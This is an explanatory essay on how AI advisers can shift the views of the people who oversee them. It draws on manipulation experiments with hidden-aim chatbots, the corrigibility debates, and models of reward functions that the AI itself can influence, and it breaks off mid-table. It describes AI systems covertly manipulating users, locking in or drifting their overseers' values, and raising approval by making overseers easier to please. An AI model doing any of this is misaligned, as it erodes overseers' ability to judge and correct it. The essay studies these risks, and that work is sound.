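*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether manipulative tactics make an AI more effective. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In every conversation, the model had a covert aim, such as turning the participant against a public policy or towards a particular investment or nutritional supplement. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear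 and guilt, with one group, and not to deceive another. A third group instead read information cards that also favoured one side.

On public policy, both versions of the AI were more effective than the cards, with no significant difference between the two versions, even though 30.3% of one version's replies contained manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% of the other's. On investments, instructions to manipulate helped the AI strengthen beliefs that already leaned its way, but not reverse opposing ones. On supplements, the AI without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. The cards were one-sided too, so these comparisons don't measure how far people moved from the view they would have held after balanced reading.

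In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants hypothetical problems about money or emotions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. One AI tried to help the participant. A second secretly aimed to promote a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

On the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to the AI with only a hidden aim, and in 12.8% after talking to the helpful one. On the financial problems, the rate was about 62% with the hidden-aim AI. For the helpful AI, the paper's abstract gives 35.8% and its results section gives 28.3%. Giving the hidden-aim AI a list of tactics as well didn't noticeably increase harmful switching. Most participants described the manipulative AIs as helpful. Everyone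 made these decisions with an AI, so the experiment can't show whether the helpful AI caused any of the harmful choices that followed its advice or merely failed to prevent them.

Averages can also hide large individual effects. In the Puppet study, Jocelyn Shen and colleagues at MIT and Carnegie Mellon had more than 1,000 people seek personal advice from GPT-4o and rate a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. When the model had instructions to serve interests other than the user's, the median shift was only 3.3 points, but the standard deviation was about 22, according to *Measuring Models' Manipulation*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Many people's beliefs hardly moved, while others' moved a long way. If four members of a five-person board were evenly split, a large shift in the fifth member's view could change the decision.

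### Many advisers with one opinion

An AI can lean towards an answer without being told to promote it. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

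Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, shaped by their developers' alignment training. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Their answers match the researchers' median from the 2024 survey, which was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. But about half of the models came out by March 2026, six months before AI Impacts published the 2024 survey, so copying it can't be the full explanation.

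This agreement could mislead a board that consults several AI systems for independent opinions. Five researchers might give it very different estimates of the risk, while five models would probably all give estimates near 10%. The board might take the models' agreement as confirmation, although much of it may come from the same training data. The choice of model could still matter a little. In Kauk's study, the typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheapest prices to 13.2% at the most expensive, so a board that paid for a better adviser would get a somewhat higher estimate. Kauk did not test whether people who read these answers adopt them.

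### How far the results apply to overseers

Most participants in the persuasion experiments were laypeople answering questions they had no responsibility for. Overseers know more and have more at stake, but expertise may not protect them as much as they expect. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with altered prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, yet the prices influenced their valuations as strongly as they influenced students'. The students admitted the influence, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. In another experiment, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without an automated aid. The six most skilled were worse at detecting difficult cancers with it.

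*Directional AI Advice* (2026) also provides evidence from real professional decisions, in a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. The researchers randomised patients' access to a chatbot whose advice leaned strongly in particular directions, and clinical decisions moved the same way. Spending on medicines fell, spending on diagnosis rose modestly, and total spending did not change. The chatbot advised the patients, so its leaning seems to have reached the doctors through them. An overseer who never consults an AI adviser could likewise absorb its opinions from staff who do.

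Anthropic's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026) is closer to the overseers' situation because it concerns how AI agents shape experts' research judgements. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* when they warn that people facing too much AI output may approve it without proper scrutiny. However, none of the experiments described here gave an AI's briefing to a developer's safety board. A board may resist influence better than an individual because its members can challenge one another, or less well if they have all read the same briefing and take one another's agreement as evidence.

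Overseers' exposure to AI also goes well beyond a single conversation. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's disclosures that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity each week, and that staff read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Other AI systems filter and summarise the records first, so they largely determine which ones people see. An experiment that measures opinion before and after a ten-minute chat can't capture the effect of reading such a selection every week for a year.

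The experiments described above measured shifts in opinion straight after the conversation, and the article on Puppet points out that such changes might fade or build up with repetition. A shift that fades within a week may still affect a board's decision if the vote comes first. If shifts build up instead, these experiments may greatly understate the influence of a regular adviser.

The experiments also leave out some of the adviser's most important choices. Hewitt, Hackenburg and their colleagues had participants rate proposals that other people had written. This is a sensible way to measure a change of opinion, but it doesn't measure how an adviser affects which proposals people consider at all. Akbulut and colleagues found that results for Indian participants differed significantly from those for British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, which is a reason for caution about generalizing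 from any single population.

### When a changed view is an improvement

A large shift in opinion can mean that people have learned something, so it is not by itself a harm. In deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced reading, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. Average opinion often changes substantially, and participants measurably gain knowledge. Few people would call this process manipulation just because it changes minds.

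Hewitt and colleagues used four such polls as a benchmark for their AI conversations, which covered the same 65 proposals. Talking to an AI tended to shift support for a proposal in the same direction as the poll had. This association was statistically significant for both political questions and questions about chatbots. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so discussing the proposals seems to have caused it. As a first check, this is fairly good news about models that only try to help.

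But the deliberative polls reduced the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left it essentially unchanged. The spread of opinions narrowed by 0.13 points in the polls and widened by about 0.1 points after the AI conversations, although the widening did not differ significantly from that in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain these differences, since other citizens are more likely than a chatbot to disagree with you, but they did not test this. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that AI advice moves people away from their initial leanings gives some reason to doubt the explanation, though their participants were making different kinds of decisions.

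Matching a deliberative poll also doesn't prove that an AI influenced people well, because someone might come to support the same proposal through a chatbot's flattery rather than by weighing the evidence. The poll is not perfectly neutral either, since experts choose what goes into the reading, much as the adviser chooses what goes into the board's briefing. Hewitt and colleagues accept that an AI could sometimes do better than a poll, for example by supplying a fact that the poll's experts had missed. Penalising the AI for moving people in a different direction would then be a mistake.

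Suppose most of the safety board favours approval, but that majority disappears once the adviser explains how uncertain the failure rate is. That is a large effect, but the members now understand their evidence better.

Shifts in how many incidents people think the board should tolerate are harder to judge as improvements. Sabour and colleagues could count good changes as well as bad ones because they had decided beforehand which option was best. Their helpful AI moved people to that option in 31.7% of the financial cases and 28.2% of the emotional ones. Nobody has a correct answer to compare the board's limit against, and the board's own view can't serve as one while the adviser is helping to form it.

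## Does "doing what the overseers want" still mean one thing?

An intent-aligned adviser has little to guide it when its overseers want nothing definite. But a wish can be indefinite in several ways, some much worse than others. The safety board's daily limit on incidents illustrates three of them.

| State of the board's wish | How it might show | What the adviser is left to choose |
|---|---|---|
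| It is vague but rules some answers out | Every member would refuse 500 incidents a day, but none can say whether 30 is too many | Perhaps little, since further questions may narrow the range |
| Several answers are equally faithful to it | The members understand limits of 20 and 30 and would be equally content with either | Which acceptable limit to propose |
| There is no fact about what the board wants | The members name 20 or 50 depending on the wording, and nothing else they believe or care about favours either number | The answer itself |

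A board could be in more than one of these states at once, such as firmly rejecting 500 while having no view between 20 and 50. Indifference is hard to tell apart from having no view. One rough test is to offer a small bonus, such as starting the research a day earlier under the limit of 30. Members indifferent between 20 and 30 should then prefer 30, while members with no view may hesitate as much as before.

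### The valet's two jobs

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) asks the reader to imagine being valet to an ageing billionaire who is writing his will. The billionaire wants to look through the family albums before he divides his money among his grandnephews, but he doesn't have time to see them all. The valet could skew the will by putting a few good pictures of one grandnephew on top. A representative selection would be fairer. Better still, the valet could ask which qualities matter to the billionaire and choose representative pictures that bear on them. The billionaire's wish is vague here, but it clearly rules out skewing the selection, and the valet can clarify it with a simple question.

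Even this job can become difficult. The billionaire says he cares only about kindness and consideration, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after some gentle coaxing. Armstrong asks whether the valet should coax him, and what the valet should do if only manipulation would bring out the truth. In another case, the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he is wrong about what he was like then. The valet could serve the man as he is, the man he used to be, or the man he imagines he used to be, and each might want something definite but different.

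In the other job, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. He asks the valet to teach him, and then to help him choose. The valet could teach him to look at administrative costs, or introduce him to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of giving that do the most good. He could also appeal to the billionaire's emotions, or emphasise health, animals or economic development. All of these approaches fit the billionaire's vague ideas, but each would leave him with different values.

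A selection of photographs can represent the albums it was drawn from. Lessons about charity have no equivalent collection to draw from, because deciding which considerations belong in a balanced course already requires some view about which ones matter. Similarly, an adviser helping a board decide how much evidence makes a system safe to trust can sample the test results fairly, but it can't sample the possible standards of evidence in the same way.

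Armstrong considers whether the AI could simply avoid bad methods, such as threats, tricks and slanted information. He thinks an AI could plausibly learn to recognise these from examples. But if it could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour of conversation, avoiding those methods would not limit what people ended up believing. He concludes that corrigibility has to be judged by its outcome, by comparing what someone ends up believing and valuing with some idealised version of that outcome. The AI therefore has to work out human values first.

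Suppose the AI discovers the billionaire's true reward function, R, a rule that scores every outcome by how much he values it. Being corrigible then seems to mean respecting R and not leading him away from it. Armstrong asks why the AI shouldn't just pursue R. He concludes that strong, long-term corrigibility is part of the problem of learning human values, and that it adds little once that problem is solved.

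The argument depends heavily on how persuasive the AI is. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI produced a 13-point shift in one conversation, which is large but far short of being able to convince anyone of anything. A ban on bad methods may therefore still have some effect with current advisers.

Armstrong also allows that the AI might not need R exactly. It could find a range of acceptable outcomes and aim somewhere inside it. Or it could learn how the person's values depend on a fact it doesn't yet know, as when someone ought to value whatever is in a locked safe. He thinks the AI would still have to do almost all the work of establishing human values. That seems too pessimistic about the range, because an adviser might know that the board would accept any limit below 50 without knowing which limit would be best.

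The charity example makes a good case that several answers can be equally faithful to a vague wish. It does not show that there is no fact about what the billionaire wants, since he would presumably object if he learned that the valet's cousins ran the "best" charities. Armstrong does not deny that there is such a fact. He writes that an AI would have to establish true human values, but if several lessons are equally faithful, there may be no single R to find.

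Armstrong expects the difficulty to grow as AI systems make more powerful and longer-term decisions. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer similarly argues that a superintelligent AI would be hard to instruct sensibly, even if it wanted to obey. He thinks we have a decent sense of what successful alignment would look like for today's systems. That is true of many tasks, but even without being superintelligent, the safety board's adviser can face a question on which the board can't say what success would be.

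### Does a good motive settle it?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied under Armstrong's post that corrigibility also concerns why an AI acts. He thinks of it as wanting to help people and understanding enough to help them well. For example, the AI should know that people benefit from understanding its real reasoning, and that it could be wrong about what they value. On this view, choosing basically any of the lessons about charity would be corrigible if the AI had no ulterior motive for the choice.

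Shah says the AI is being incorrigible if it teaches the lesson about administrative costs because charities would then be easier for it to evaluate, but corrigible if it does so because it has noticed that the billionaire is very frugal. Ideally, he adds, the AI would describe all the lessons that might convince the billionaire and ask him which way of being convinced he would endorse.

This is a good answer to the charge that the adviser has betrayed anyone. If several lessons are equally faithful, an adviser that picks one in good faith is still trying to do what the billionaire wants. Two well-meaning advisers could lead two similar boards to limits of 20 and 50, and both could be intent-aligned. But then knowing that an adviser is intent-aligned isn't enough to predict which limit its board will adopt.

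A good motive also gives the adviser no reason to build on one of the billionaire's traits rather than another. He may be both frugal and fond of animals. Asking him which lesson he would prefer is probably the best remedy, because it at least shows him that there are other lessons. However, he may have no settled view on how he would like to be convinced, and the adviser still chooses which lessons to list. Shah accepts that nobody has a good definition of an AI's motivation or a good way to test for bad motives, though he expects both problems to be tractable.

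### The overseer before or after the advice

The billionaire's decline made it unclear which of his selves to serve. The same problem arises when the adviser causes the change. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argued about this in the comments on Armstrong's post.

Christiano had described his approach a year earlier, in the essay *Corrigibility*. He wants AI systems that act on the overseer's present preferences, including the preference to be able to correct the AI. Such a system doesn't need to understand the overseer perfectly at first, because even with a rough understanding it can predict that the overseer would like it to understand better. It therefore helps to correct its own mistakes.

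Christiano describes a broad "basin of attraction" in which systems that start close enough to the right behaviour tend to move closer to it. In *Corrigibility*, he compares such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than someone on a balance beam who could fall at any moment.

In Dai's counterexample, an AI that hides nothing tells Christiano that he probably ought to value something, X, that he doesn't value now, and offers to go through the most important arguments on both sides. But its understanding of moral philosophy gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument, and its efforts to make the arguments easy to follow also make them very convincing. Christiano could ask many questions, get only honest answers, and still end up wrongly valuing X. Christiano's proposed test, asking the AI what it was trying to achieve, would reveal nothing wrong.

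Dai then asks whether a corrigible AI serves the original user, who didn't value X, or the current one, who does. If it should serve the original user, the basin disappears, because the only person available to correct the AI now values X and nothing pushes it back towards the earlier view. If it serves the current user, the corrections still work, but they lead towards a target that the AI can change.

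Christiano chose the current user, because he agreed that only this choice gives a basin of attraction. He accepted that the AI could change the user's values, as could the user or anything else in the world. He wants the AI to change those values in the way the user wants, so that people with AI help are no worse off than people who reflect in the ordinary way. Someone who has to answer a moral question quickly may get it wrong with or without an AI. An AI that understood this could be cautious about irreversible commitments, as a careful person would be.

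Another reason to favour the current overseer is that an adviser serving the original one could protect against bad influence only by also disregarding what the overseer has since learned. Suppose again that most of the safety board favours approval until the adviser explains how uncertain the failure rate is. An adviser loyal to the original board would have to keep working towards approval, against the wishes of a board that now understands the evidence better.

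Dai still worried that small errors in the AI's understanding of how users want their values to change could add up to a large drift. He added that caution might not help much if other areas of thought were advancing very fast. He also pointed out that a user may have little idea of how they want their values to change. The outcome would then depend largely on what the AI tends to do in such cases, and might be very different from where ordinary reflection would have led.

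If the board doesn't know what limit it wants, the adviser can ask how it would like to decide. If the board has no view on that either, there may be no further question that would help. But most people do have some wishes about how their views should change. For instance, they would rather learn relevant facts than respond to flattery. Those wishes rule out some ways of changing and leave many others open, so Dai's argument shows that several ways can be equally faithful to the overseer. It would show that there is no fact about what the overseer wants only if the overseer had no relevant wishes at all.

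The dispute about original and current overseers doesn't depend on vagueness. The board could want exactly 20 in January and exactly 50 in June. "What the board wants" would then be ambiguous only until someone specifies the date. Philosophers and AI researchers have tried to say formally which date should count.

Christiano and Dai came to agree on more than they had at first. Dai proposed listing value drift, vague wishes and help with moral questions as problems that corrigibility does not solve by itself, and Christiano agreed, though he considered them less pressing than alignment.

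### Changing values by accident

Dai has also argued that aligned AI systems could corrupt human values unintentionally. He compares human values to an image classifier that does well on ordinary pictures but may fail on unfamiliar ones, and may fail badly on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs designed to fool it. He thinks people's judgements probably make sense in a fairly small range of situations and are almost random outside it.

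An AI could take people outside that range while sincerely trying to help them. It could give them power faster than they mature morally, or offer them entertainment they can't resist. It could produce a philosophical argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong, perhaps because they asked for one. Even trying to find out what people most want could amount to searching for cases where their judgement fails.

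A simple model, with invented figures, shows how such a search could go wrong. An adviser drafts several proposals and gives the board the one its members will like most on first reading. Their liking is the sum of how good they would find the proposal after careful thought and a passing appeal unrelated to its merits. If the two parts are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of the winner's lead over the average draft comes from passing appeal. With 10 drafts, the board overrates the winner by about 1.1 standard deviations of that appeal, and with 1,000 drafts by about 2.3. The winner's real merit also increases with more drafts, so the search is useful, but the board overrates the winner more, even if the adviser doesn't intend it.

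One critic objected that a person's values can't be wrong, because there is nothing to compare them with. Dai replied that some values seem more arbitrary than others. For example, a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting someone's brain seems to deserve less respect than one they learned as a child or can justify philosophically. The critic also suggested that, faced with two completely alien situations, he would be indifferent between them rather than rank them at random. Dai partly agreed. He said that if a situation is too strange, people can't build a mental model of it and so can't evaluate it.

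That concession comes closest to showing that there is sometimes no fact about what people want, but it applies only to situations people can't picture. The safety board can easily picture 30 incidents a day. A board that had to say what a superintelligent AI should value in a society unlike any so far might be in the position Dai describes.

Another commenter thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a quick judgement is misleading them. Dai agreed that this sometimes works. But quick judgement and careful reasoning can both go wrong in the same direction, especially when people want a conclusion to be true.

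### The messiah

A thought experiment from the same debate compares a corrigible AI with a messiah, an extraordinarily wise and charismatic leader who sincerely wants to help his followers. He listens to criticism, explains his intentions, and helps people understand what they want. He would count as corrigible by most descriptions, but he might also believe that his followers should all drink cyanide, and they might happily do it.

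The thought experiment's author doesn't expect a corrigible superintelligence to do anything so crude, and imagines a gentler failure. An AI saves the world from a crisis and ends hunger and disease. People gradually move into a virtual world that it runs for them, approving of each step, until nearly all of them have chosen to spend eternity in blissful tranquillity. The last moral philosopher on Earth then asks about the suffering of wild animals. The AI agrees that the others would have wanted to help the animals if they had thought about it before making that choice. But they never did, and now they would strongly disapprove of being disturbed.

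This story illustrates that people can approve of every step towards an outcome they would have rejected on reflection. It doesn't show that people's wants are vague or absent, because it depends on there being a fact about what they would have wanted after reflection, and the AI even reports that fact. As the author admits, the conclusion rests on an intuition that most outcomes people could reach through a series of attractive suggestions are bad.

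One critic asked why people with far more time, knowledge and intelligence than we have would make so much worse decisions. He added that one could tell the same story about a civilisation that never built AI but gradually discovered new technologies and became smarter. Another critic pointed out that a corrigible messiah would stop when told to, so his followers could prevent any harm they noticed in time. That is an advantage over an AI that resists correction, but it helps less if the advice has also changed what people regard as harm.

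The most relevant exchange was about how much freedom an approval-seeking AI has. The author thought that seeking high approval now would leave a huge number of important things undetermined. A critic replied that an instruction to choose the action with the highest expected score leaves no freedom at all. Mathematically, the critic is right, apart from ties, if each action has one score. But an unsettled board may give the same action different scores depending on how it is described. It might rate approval at 10,000 tasks a day highly after reading about "a tenfold improvement" and poorly after reading about "30 incidents a day". There is then no highest score until the adviser chooses a wording.

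An AI trying to fulfill a perfectly clear wish can change a person's other beliefs as a by-product. One commenter imagined asking an AI to help him survive. To do so, the AI converts him to a religion, because belonging to a church would give him a support group. The commenter preferred to call this a failure of corrigibility, though the AI could have made the mistake honestly by regarding the conversion as ordinary education.

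### Two hundred small tilts

Dai's worry about snowballing errors is easier to judge with numbers, although the following example is invented. A head of safety consults an AI adviser on 200 working days about how far AI systems can be trusted to do alignment research unchecked. On a scale from 0 to 100, she starts at 30. The adviser has no wish to change her mind, but it happens to explain reassuring evidence slightly more clearly than worrying evidence. Each consultation therefore raises her trust by 0.2 points, and the total change is

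200 × 0.2 = 40

She finishes the year at 70. If the adviser's tilts were equally likely to go in either direction, most of them would cancel out. Each tilt has a squared size of 0.04. For independent tilts these squares add up, giving 8 after 200 consultations, and the typical distance from the starting point is the square root of that:

0.2 × √200 = √8 ≈ 2.8

| Consultations | Shift from a constant tilt | Typical shift from random tilts |
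|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 20 points | 2.0 points |
| 200 | 40 points | 2.8 points |

Armstrong writes that partial safeguards can at best turn an AI's manipulation of people into a random walk. He means this as a limitation, but a random walk would remove about 93% of the drift here. That requires the tilts to be very evenly balanced. If 60% went towards trust and 40% against, the overseer's view would still move 8 points towards trust on average.

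Christiano's basin of attraction would work as intended throughout the year, but it would not prevent the drift. Suppose the adviser's estimate of her view starts 10 points off, and her feedback after each consultation halves the error. Her view also moves by 0.2 points each time, so the error soon settles at about 0.2 points. Anyone who checked the adviser's estimate on the day she reached 70 would find it almost exactly right.

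Ordinary experiments would probably miss a tilt this small. If individual shifts varied as much as in the Puppet study (a standard deviation of about 22 points), it would take about 46,000 participants to measure the average effect of one consultation to within 0.2 points with 95% confidence.

The example is pessimistic in assuming that every shift lasts, since some of the shifts Simon measured had faded within a week. If just 5% of the accumulated shift faded between consultations, the drift would level off at about 4 points, where the 5% lost equals the 0.2 points that each consultation adds. Less of the shift would fade if the head of safety turned her current view into a written policy every month and the adviser began the next briefing from that policy.

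## Which preferences should count when the AI can change them?

In the last example, the head of safety's trust in unchecked AI research rose from 30 to 70 over the year. In December her adviser proposed that AI systems check one another's work, a plan she liked by then but would have refused in January. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's views an AI should serve when its own actions helped produce one of them. Christiano and Dai debated much the same question informally. A mathematical model lets us calculate what an AI would do under each answer.

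### A reward function for each state of mind

AI researchers commonly describe a decision problem by listing the possible states of the world, the actions the AI can take, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The AI looks for the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score over a number of steps called the *horizon*. In the standard version, the reward function never changes.

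Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, which covers anything that affects how the person judges the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state of mind has its own reward function. At every step, the AI takes an action that may change the world, the person's state of mind, or both. Every reward function scores that action, including those for states of mind the person isn't in at the time. The model has no rule for which score should count.

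Which preferences count doesn't matter if one policy is best by all of them. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every reachable reward function, where "reachable" means that the person could come to have it under some policy. If no briefing could make the safety board tolerate 500 incidents a day, a reward function that tolerates that many isn't reachable and doesn't count.

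The model assumes that the AI knows every reward function and exactly how its actions change people, so any difficulty that remains is not due to the AI's ignorance. It also assumes that people have definite scores at every moment, though members of an unsettled board may not.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In that state, Bob scores exposure at -100 and being left alone at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores them at +100 and -100.

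Suppose the AI exposes Bob at every one of H steps, and each step counts by the values he holds when it begins. The first exposure scores -100 and the remaining H - 1 score +100 each:

-100 + 100(H - 1) = 100(H - 2)

Over five steps, exposure scores 300, while doing nothing scores 10 × 5 = 50. Over two steps, exposure would score 0 and doing nothing 20, so the AI would leave Bob alone. Over three or more steps, the AI scores higher by converting him.

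The verdict depends on whose values are used for scoring. The table gives the totals over five steps if Bob starts in his natural state of mind.

| Whose values count | Always expose Bob | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's own at each step | 300 | 50 |
| Natural Bob's throughout | -500 | 50 |
| Converted Bob's throughout | 500 | -500 |

Using Bob's initial values protects whatever values he has when the AI first interacts with him. If he is in his natural state then, exposure scores -500, which seems to protect him. If he has already become a conspiracy theorist, his initial values are those in the bottom row, and the AI will keep him supplied with theories. If something else returned him to his natural state halfway through, the AI would convert him again, against his present wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob from time to time what he wants may not help,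 because if the AI has kept him converted, he will ask to stay that way.

The total of 300 means something only if the two Bobs use the same scale. Someone could defend the top row by arguing that -100 must not be negative enough, because if natural Bob really hates the idea of being converted, he should give it a score low enough to outweigh all the later pleasure. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

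Adding up scores in this way can even override a preference that the person holds in every state of mind. In another example, the person gives inaction 5 points and influence 0 in one state of mind, and 25 and 20 in the other, so they prefer inaction in both. But over five steps inaction scores 25, while influencing the person four times and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85. The total is higher because influence moves the person into the second state of mind, where they score everything higher. An adviser could similarly raise its score by making overseers easier to please, without doing anything that they want in either state of mind.

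### Eight rules and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each a different rule for deciding which values count. All of them can either lead to unwanted influence or leave the AI doing little or nothing.

| Rule | What counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at each step | Unwanted influence: the AI gains by making the person easier to please |
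| Final reward | The values the person ends up with | Unwanted influence: earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The values the person starts with | Unwanted influence: it can lock those values in, or make the person's later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The values the person would have had at each step without the AI | Unwanted influence where those values favour it, and no credit for helping the person improve on them |
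| Constrained real-time reward | The person's values at each step, but the AI must leave them to develop as they would have without it | Paralysis |
| Myopic reward | The person's present values, looking one step ahead | Unwanted influence that pays off at once, and a less capable AI |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that someone has picked as correct | Unwanted influence, particularly if they picked badly |
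| ParetoUD | Every reachable set of values: each must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction, and no other policy that passes may be better by one set and worse by none | Paralysis when the sets of values disagree sharply |

Unlike real-time reward, final reward favours converting Bob even when there is only one step, because Bob, once converted, scores his own conversion at +100.

Initial reward fails in a less obvious way in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Under initial reward, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there because that was his ambition at the start, even though he will come to dislike the life and score every step of it at -10. An AI can therefore have reason to change someone's values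 even under a rule that ignores such changes. Natural shifts reward gives the same wrong result. Under real-time reward, which gave the wrong result for Bob, the assistant correctly leaves Derek alone.

Only the constrained rule and ParetoUD handle both men acceptably, both by having the AI do nothing. But ParetoUD sometimes allows the AI to act. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could talk Taylor into either. Taylor's undecided self, cook self and teacher self all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so ParetoUD allows the AI to encourage either career, though it doesn't determine which.

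These rules resemble some existing training methods. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward, since people click on what they want at that moment. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare answers after reading them, which is closer to final reward and might partly explain why chatbots flatter. These parallels depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that reading an answer can change the values by which the reader judges it, which is quite plausible for a board that rates briefings after reading them.

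### What a shorter horizon fixes

Converting Bob raises the AI's total score only over three or more steps, so one possible remedy is to stop the AI from planning that far ahead. This helps with some kinds of influence. An AI that plans three steps ahead can't discover in training a manipulation that takes ten, and it has less time to make up the score it loses by changing someone. Carroll and colleagues also consider simple problems in which a person can move from one state of mind to a second but not back. They prove that if the best long-run average score after the change is higher than any available without it, real-time reward will favour influence once the horizon is long enough.

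But an AI with a short horizon also ignores the later harm from influence. For example, a misleading headline gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon could make it worthwhile to get users addicted, which takes more time. In one constructed example, influence is the best policy at horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not at shorter or longer ones, so neither shortening nor lengthening the horizon is right in every case.

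It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. A recommender may choose only the next video, but base that choice on predicted viewing time for the whole session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results, it will eventually behave like a system that plans whole sessions, provided its predictions are accurate and its users' behaviour is stable. Likewise, an adviser that plans only today's briefing could learn to influence the board over the long term if its developers score briefings by how content the board is at the end of the year.

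### The same numbers in another story

Carroll and colleagues then retell Bob's example with different characters. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to work out, which would give her energy. Tired Diana scores a nudge at -100 and being left alone at +10. Energised Diana scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at -100, even when she imagines being tired again.

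Diana's case has exactly the same numbers as Bob's, but many people who want the AI to leave Bob alone will want it to nudge Diana. If they are right about both, any rule based only on the numbers will get at least one case wrong. Someone who thinks the AI should respect Diana's wish to stay on the couch can apply the same rule to both cases, and Carroll and colleagues admit that nudging her may be paternalistic.

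One could reply that the model omits the relevant facts, namely that conspiracy theories are generally false and exercise is generally healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model is incomplete in this way, but doubt that designers could identify and measure every relevant fact for an AI that works in many different settings. The reply also helps less with the safety board, because a limit of fifty incidents a day isn't false in the way that a conspiracy theory is. If an adviser moves the board's limit from ten to fifty, two observers who agree on every score could still disagree about whether the board lost its caution or got over an exaggerated fear.

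### The board's three options

Suppose the safety board can refuse the new model, approve it for 1,000 tasks a day, or approve it for 10,000. The members could come to accept ten incidents a day or fifty, depending on the briefing. The scores below are invented.

| Decision | Expected incidents a day | Score with a limit of ten | Score with a limit of fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
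| Approve for 1,000 tasks | 3 | +3 | +3 |
| Approve for 10,000 tasks | 30 | -10 | +10 |

The problem is normatively ambiguous because the best decision differs between the two columns. Under final reward, the adviser should open with "a tenfold improvement", persuade the board to accept a limit of fifty and earn +10. The same approach is best under real-time reward if the values that count are those the members hold when they vote. Under initial reward, the adviser should seek the smaller approval if the board starts with a limit of ten. If the board already accepts fifty, the adviser should seek the larger approval and reassure any member who begins to waver.

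Natural shifts reward and the constrained rule require an estimate of the limit the board would have reached without the adviser. The constrained rule could also stop the adviser from explaining how uncertain the failure rate is, if the explanation would change the limit. Myopic reward gives the adviser no reason to influence later votes, but the adviser may still flatter the members in the current briefing if they rate the briefing after reading it. Privileged reward requires somebody to name the correct limit, which the board can't do.

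ParetoUD does better here than its reputation suggests. Approval for 1,000 tasks scores higher than refusal in both columns, while approval for 10,000 fails under the limit of ten. The adviser should therefore recommend approval for 1,000, and it can do so without knowing which limit the board currently holds, which is an advantage when the board's views are unsettled.

But this result depends on the board refusing if the adviser does nothing. If the draft resolution instead approves 10,000 tasks unless a member objects, inaction scores -10 by one limit and +10 by the other. Approval for 1,000 tasks now fails, because +3 is less than +10, and only approval for 10,000 passes. So whoever drafts the default in effect chooses the recommendation. Carroll and colleagues faced a similar choice in their clickbait example, where they counted showing ordinary news as inaction and called this somewhat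 arbitrary.

The recommendation also changes if the adviser could persuade the board to tolerate no incidents at all. A board with that view would score even three incidents a day below zero, so refusal would be the only option that passes. Each additional view an adviser can produce adds another possible veto, so ParetoUD may be most restrictive for the most persuasive advisers.

### Learning a wish without steering it

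One can ask whether an AI could learn what someone wants without affecting the answer, instead of asking which of several values it should serve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that such a learning process might have. The process is *unriggable* if nothing the AI does can change, on average, which reward function it learns. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the AI's actions can reveal but not alter.

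In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 and being a doctor brings 1, so the child would like the parent to say "banker".

| What the parents would answer | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
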